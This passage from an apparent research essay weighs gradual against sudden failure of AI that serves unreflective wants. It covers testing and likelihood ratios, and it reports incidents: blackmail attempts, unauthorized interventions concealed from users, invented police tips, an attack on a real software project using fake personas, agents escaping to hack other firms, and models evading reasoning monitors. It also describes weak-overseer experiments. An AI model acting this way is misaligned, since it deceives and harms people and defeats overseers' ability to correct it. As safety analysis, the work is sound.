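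P can also differ between people harmed by the same failure. A pupil with 9 months of school left when the tutor arrives will leave before anyone can see the failure in exam results, so the school's correction comes too late for her. OpenAI's correction also came too late for anyone who had already acted on GPT-4o's flattery.

Nobody would know these numbers in advance. The hospitals have to detect the decline within 7 years, because the repair takes 8 of the 15. If detection is equally likely to come at any time in the first 20 years, they have a 35% chance of succeeding. More capable AI could worsen these odds, because faster agents shorten P, greater dependence lengthens R, and a system that people like more may lengthen D. AI can also help people detect and repair harm sooner, but a monitor trained on the same users' satisfaction would probably miss the same failures.

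### Can people check an AI that extrapolates?

An AI could prevent harm from acting on unreflective preferences only if it correctly predicted what people would regret. Yudkowsky planned for such an AI to fail visibly and safely when people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. That would catch cases where the AI detects its own uncertainty. If it were confident but wrong, it would carry on, and someone would have to examine its plans to find the mistake.

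But good plans may look like mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage. He expects something about any good future to horrify people today. In a similar example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build an AI that extrapolates their wishes, look at the future it plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. They can't tell from their horror whether the AI has malfunctioned or has made moral progress. If they instead refuse to look, to avoid the temptation to interfere, they may miss a technical error that destroys the world.

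Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. This would give the programmers less opportunity to rewrite results they disliked. But they could not safely keep trying new versions until one passed. Arbital warns that the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Suppose each version has a 10% chance of being sound, a 70% chance of being visibly flawed, and a 20% chance of having a flaw that the judge can't see. The judge rejects the visibly flawed ones, but two thirds of those that pass have a hidden flaw. Trying more versions makes it more likely that one will pass, but it doesn't lower that fraction.

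Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI should heed warnings more readily than instructions. If people's distant future selves would tell it to stop, it should listen even when people today can't understand why. It should require much more certainty and agreement before taking an action because those future selves would want it. He later moved this rule out of the AI's starting design because he worried that it would make the programmers' early choices too hard to change. The rule still seems sensible for many ordinary decisions, since a needless pause often does little harm and an action that nobody understands may be irreversible.

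Short extrapolations are easier to check, because the user would agree with them as soon as someone explained them. If the AI explains its reasoning and the user still disagrees, that is good evidence that the AI has made a mistake.

### What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI's current policy mostly stays within this short distance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec, in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider that they once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it shows them this assumption and lets them correct it. This requirement, like the rule that models should check before carrying out a request the user may regret, should expose many mistakes early if the user can recognize them.

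OpenAI's revision has mixed implications for self-produced satisfaction. Users may explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but Infobae reports that the model should not infer such a preference just from a guess about what they want to hear. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance because it wants the model to adapt its style to each user, based on their context and feedback. But style is hard to separate from flattery, and a model that learned from feedback how warm to be could become steadily more flattering without changing its answers to factual questions.

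OpenAI also lowered the rank of its rule that models should control and communicate side effects, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he notes that, according to Claude Opus, the change has no practical effect given what users could already do. An override is convenient for routine work but more worrying when a task has permanent side effects, because an impatient user could waive a protection they would later wish they had kept.

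Under Anthropic's constitution, it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the two documents have become more different. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has followed a rule. A model with good judgement might anticipate regrets that no rule covers, but its users would find it harder to tell when that judgement had failed.

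Like Anthropic's constitution, the Model Spec now explicitly asks models to support human oversight and correction. If the models comply, a developer could still withdraw a model that pleased its users while harming them, but the developer would first have to discover the harm and then take away something its customers liked.

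## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried at some length to find a bet that would separate their views of AI progress. They struggled, partly because each thought his own view already fitted the world well. The same difficulty arises in working out whether an AI that serves unreflective wants will fail slowly or suddenly. On both views, weak systems mostly please their users, and developers fix most of the small faults that appear while measured scores go up. Even a sudden disaster at the end would not show which view was right, since in Christiano's own story a slow loss of control can end in a rapid collapse.

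### Danaher's objection and the con man

The obvious proposal is to test AI systems while they are still weak. The philosopher John Danaher, quoted on Arbital, stated it as an objection to predictions of catastrophe. According to the objection, if engineers rigorously test an AI in a constrained environment before they release it, the tests should ensure that it poses no existential risk.

Arbital answers the objection with an analogy. Drawing balls at random from one barrel gives statistical guarantees about the next balls from that barrel, but none about balls from a different one. A weak AI and its stronger successor are more like two barrels than one. A good property of the weak AI may still carry over, but people need a specific reason to expect it to. The objection also assumes careful engineers. The fastest project may not have them, and a team that finds nothing that passes its tests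 may eventually lower its standards.

People learn even less from testing an AI that knows what they hope to see. This alarmed Danaher because it seemed to mean that no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky accepted the conclusion for one kind of evidence, the short-term results of an AI's outward behaviour. Suppose a man has promised to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. If you keep asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, he will keep handing them over whether he is an altruist or a con man.

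Danaher later compared this suspicion to the religious argument that malaria may serve some good purpose that people can't see. On this comparison, if an AI might only be pretending to be nice, God might only be pretending to be evil. Arbital replies that a con man has an obvious reason to seem friendly, while any link from malaria to a hidden good is strained. It also allows that evidence could be obtained. A nervous investor could deal only with entrepreneurs who had worn a thought recorder since birth, because it would have captured their first idea of fooling thought recorders. For an AI, the equivalent would be a permanent log of its reasoning that begins before it can hide anything.

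Unlike the con man, who intends to cheat, an AI that acts on unreflective wants could pass the same tests honestly. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* repeats an analogy from Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants want to help, some want to steal the money, and others just want to keep the child happy in the short run, even if that harms the child later. This last group would do very well in the interview without lying.

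### How far should an observation move someone?

Yudkowsky's point about the five-dollar bills is that their likelihood ratio is close to one. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right. To update on the observation, a person multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a researcher thinks gradual and sudden failure are equally likely, and a new model then passes all its safety tests. She gives this clean result a 95% probability if failure will be sudden, because nothing should have gone wrong yet, and 90% if it will be gradual, because a few mild harms might already show. The result is about 1.06 times as likely under sudden failure, so her probability of sudden failure rises from 50% to about 51%.

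Ten clean results would bring her odds to 1.7 to 1 if they were independent, but they aren't, because a con man who hands over one bill will hand over the other nine too.

Suppose that developers patch a fault, it doesn't appear in the next several models, and it then returns in new forms when a stronger model has more options. She gives this a probability of 0.6 if failure will be sudden and 0.2 if it will be gradual. The ratio is 3, which moves even odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that failure will be sudden. It would take about twenty independent clean tests to shift her odds as much.

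These numbers are invented, and the 0.2 is easy to dispute. Christiano also expects patches to stop working eventually, so one of his supporters might say 0.5 instead. The same observation would then move even odds only to 1.2 to 1. Both sides therefore need to write down their probabilities before they see the evidence, so that neither can decide afterwards that it expected the result.

### Six things to measure

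The most useful observations are ones to which the two views give very different probabilities.

| What to observe | If failure is gradual | If failure is sudden | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value across model generations | A small loss with each generation | Steady or rising value, then a large loss within a generation or two | Give people more information and time, then ask them to judge each generation's results |
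| Patched faults | They return soon, at about the same size | They stay away, then return much worse when models gain options | Test every new model for old faults in new forms |
| Approval now and regret later | The gap widens steadily | The gap stays small until a system finds a powerful new way to please or change people | Have the same users rate the same help at once and months later |
| New options in a safe test | Mild misuse appears first and grows with the options | Good behaviour continues until a harmful option pays | Add options one at a time in a simulation |
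| Sizes of incidents | Many small, some medium, few large | Many small, almost none medium, then a huge one | Log every fault before anyone fixes it |
| Repair times | They lengthen as people depend more on AI | They stay short until repair becomes impossible | Practise withdrawing systems, and time it |

Recent models show no clear decline on alignment tests, and larger ones do better on some. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most such tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, which is roughly how a mild early decline might look. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the two models could differ in alignment despite their similar scores.

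Most of these tests check for misfires and provide little evidence about what people would endorse on reflection. If researchers did measure that, a long run of steady results followed by a collapse with no earlier dip would count against the gradual view. A decline that began early and stayed smooth even after systems could resist correction would count against the sudden view.

Blackmail is the best-known case of a patched fault. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one 2025 set-up. Anthropic changed its training, and several later models did not attempt blackmail in the same test, though the company warned that they might have known about the test. In new simulations in 2026, some agents sabotaged code or helped to cover up fraud. In one of these simulations,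 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorization in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of the interventions. These results are weak evidence that the old fault returned in a new form, because the tests covered different companies' models, in scenarios that researchers had selected to find failures.

A smaller incident fits the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy better. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on web pages, with instructions that forbade several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. The model found a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it to the police. The tip was classified as spam, so it never reached the investigation. It would count against the sudden view if faults like this keep returning promptly and at the same modest size, and against the gradual view if patches hold for years and then fail badly.

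For wishes that people come to regret, the most important measure is the gap between their approval at the time and their later regret. *RLHS* measured it for shoppers, and the ratings of Claude conversations showed that users can approve of exchanges that leave them with false beliefs. Neither result shows how the gap changes from one model generation to the next. Researchers could repeat the same study on every new model, following up months later in the case of personal advice. If the gap stayed flat while models became much better at pleasing people, that would count against the gradual view. A gap that widened steadily from the beginning would give people early warning, contrary to the sudden view.

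In a written debate with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano proposed a way to test how AIs act when they gain new options. Researchers would give an AI an overseer that corrects it whenever it cheats, but make the overseer weak enough for a sufficiently clever AI to disable. They would then repeat the test with more and more capable AIs. Some might make clumsy attempts to disable the overseer first, while others might behave well until they could succeed and then disable it on the first try.

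Christiano thought the second pattern quite likely in such experiments, so he too expects sudden changes on a small scale. He disagrees with Yudkowsky more about how much people can learn from those changes in advance. He also thought that experiments with a weak overseer might never reveal the failure, because language models learn from human writing and human ratings and so may have learned to behave under any overseer up to human level.

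An incident from July 2026 comes fairly close to this experiment. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

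A difference that large suggests a threshold, but four models are too few to show whether the change is sudden or gradual. The replays also started partway along a path that Mythos 5 had taken, which may have made it more likely than the others to take the next step. Clumsy attempts long before any system can succeed would weaken the sudden view, while the gradual view would be weaker if several capable systems behaved perfectly until their first opportunity to gain by misbehaving.

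Comparing incidents by size requires a scale. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's intended limits and by how deceptive it was. This works well for break-ins but poorly for cases where people get what they wanted and later regret it, because a chatbot that flatters a willing user hasn't exceeded the user's limits and perhaps hasn't deceived anyone.

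The largest search so far also covered only one kind of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The company found the four break-ins it already knew about and nothing else as severe. If each year's worst incident is only a little worse than the last, that would support the gradual view. A jump from trivial incidents to an enormous one would support the sudden view, subject to an important qualification about repairs, discussed below.

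OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o less than two days after noticing the problem, but noticing a problem can take much longer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards. Two cases can't establish a trend, but a company could collect its own data through a yearly drill in which it withdraws a popular model for a day and times how long customers take to resume normal work.

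If repair times stayed the same as people came to rely heavily on AI, that would be evidence against the gradual view. Longer repair times would support the gradual view but would be only weak evidence against the sudden view, because a sudden failure could happen at any level of dependence. If a system that could resist correction failed badly and people still reversed the damage quickly, that would be stronger evidence against the sudden view.

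### Why the speed of AI progress matters

All these predictions depend on takeoff speed, how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano's gradual scenario needs time for AI to spread through the economy, so a fast enough takeoff would bring him closer to the sudden picture, as he acknowledged in *What failure looks like*. Evidence of rapid progress therefore makes the slow version of his account less relevant but doesn't refute it.

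Fast progress can also make a gradual failure seem sudden to the people studying it. In the earlier example with nine plans, true value is −1 at capability level 4, −14 at level 6 and −48 at level 8. Suppose researchers begin a one-year study of users' regrets at level 4. They publish their first warning at level 6 if AI gains a level every six months, but at level 8 if it gains one every three months, even though the true value at each level is the same in both cases.

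In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky compared the arrival of general AI to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Earlier machines didn't fly, then one did, and nobody could have predicted the day from trends in the travel industry. Cotra answered on Christiano's behalf that the first aeroplane changed travel only after years of investment, and that in Christiano's view AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened. Christiano expects smooth progress in anything that many people are working hard to improve.

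Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to betting on whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world economy reached sustained growth of 7% a year. Christiano gave this a probability of one third. Yudkowsky thought such an early proof would fit his view better, since he sees no reason why AI must transform the economy before it becomes dangerous, but he was reluctant to commit to high odds. In November 2026, while the world economy was still growing far more slowly than 7% a year, AI produced a proof, which Mowshowitz describes as coming via Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

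If we generously put Yudkowsky's probability at two thirds, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in his favour. This is a modest shift, and Christiano had said such a proof would not surprise him much. The proof is also evidence about how AI's abilities relate to economic growth, which is a rather different question from whether an AI that pleases people will abruptly start to harm them.

Newer evidence concerns the pace of AI research. In spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. The apparent jump rested mainly on Anthropic's Mythos model, and an unusually large training run might have explained it. By November the evidence was stronger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11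 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and notes that even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. One sceptic complained that too much was missing, and Cotra agreed that the debate badly needs more concrete evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

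Mowshowitz also points out that progress looks different to outsiders. People who see only the public models could conclude that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. With Anthropic's internal models included, the progress looks like a general acceleration. Similarly, people who judge failures only by released products could think a problem was sudden when the developer had seen it grow gradually.

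METR's estimate supports an acceleration in AI progress but gives little reason to expect a sudden jump. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2021 discussion, distinguished between the two. He expected AI to speed up AI research until progress became extremely fast. He regarded a single discovery far beyond its predecessors as a separate and much rarer event, which would coincide with that acceleration only by chance.

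### Would there be a warning shot?

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to make people act but small enough to survive. Christiano and Alfour disagreed about whether one would come and whether it would help. Christiano expected people to see real failures or convincing laboratory demonstrations before any AI tried to seize power for the sake of reward. He thought the leading companies would respond, and guessed they would delay by three to six months if the risk looked significant but subtle, and by one or two years in his typical bad case. Alfour expected a capable AI to wait to seize power until it would probably succeed. He also expected companies to dismiss a laboratory demonstration on the grounds that their deployed system was fine.

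The events of 2026 partly support both views. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Christiano said in November that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. He now considers the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and puts it at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

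Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how frightening reports about agents appear and others soon explain them away as poor programming or bad security. The article itself expresses doubt that the agents act of their own volition, but acknowledges that the software can still do terrible damage. So there were warnings, as Christiano expected, but many people did not take them as warnings.

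The escalation from May to July is some evidence against the strictest sudden view, because the agents gave themselves away long before they could have overpowered anyone. But it concerns misfires, and people didn't need years of reflection to object to being hacked.

Good repairs can also remove warnings. Christiano wrote in 2019 that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see medium-sized ones. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay its bills, and the agent wrongly sends someone $100. The firm adds a check that catches every mistaken payment up to $1 million. It will now never suffer the $50,000 mistake that would have persuaded its directors to take the agent off the job, and the next mistake it suffers will be larger than $1 million.

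Developers' repairs complicate the evidence from incident sizes. A lack of mid-sized incidents could mean that failure is naturally sudden, or that developers have been competently repairing a gradual one. For example, after its agents misbehaved on real websites, Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. This was clearly sensible, but it will also mean fewer incidents like the ones that alarmed people. Developers shouldn't leave faults in place as warnings, but they can record each one before fixing it, along with an estimate of the harm it would have done in a more capable system.

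Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives a reason to expect many failed attempts. Today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable, which for now protects people from an abrupt takeover. He worries more about the slower harm from rebuilding human work around AI to make it reliable. But the protection against takeover could disappear quickly. If a plan has 100 steps and every one must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the plan in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time. Attempts that fail visibly but had a serious chance of success would come mostly in the middle of that range, and AI might pass through it in months.

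### Could present methods detect a rising risk?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of this assessment, including that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

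In October, METR published a review of the assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

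Safe behavior from weak systems is only weakly reassuring, since Yudkowsky expects it too. If Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it has risen, such a report should move even odds only to about 1.3 to 1 in favor of low risk.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at a different danger, that AI could accelerate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned this nearly four months later. If AI advances at twice its earlier pace, it makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months.
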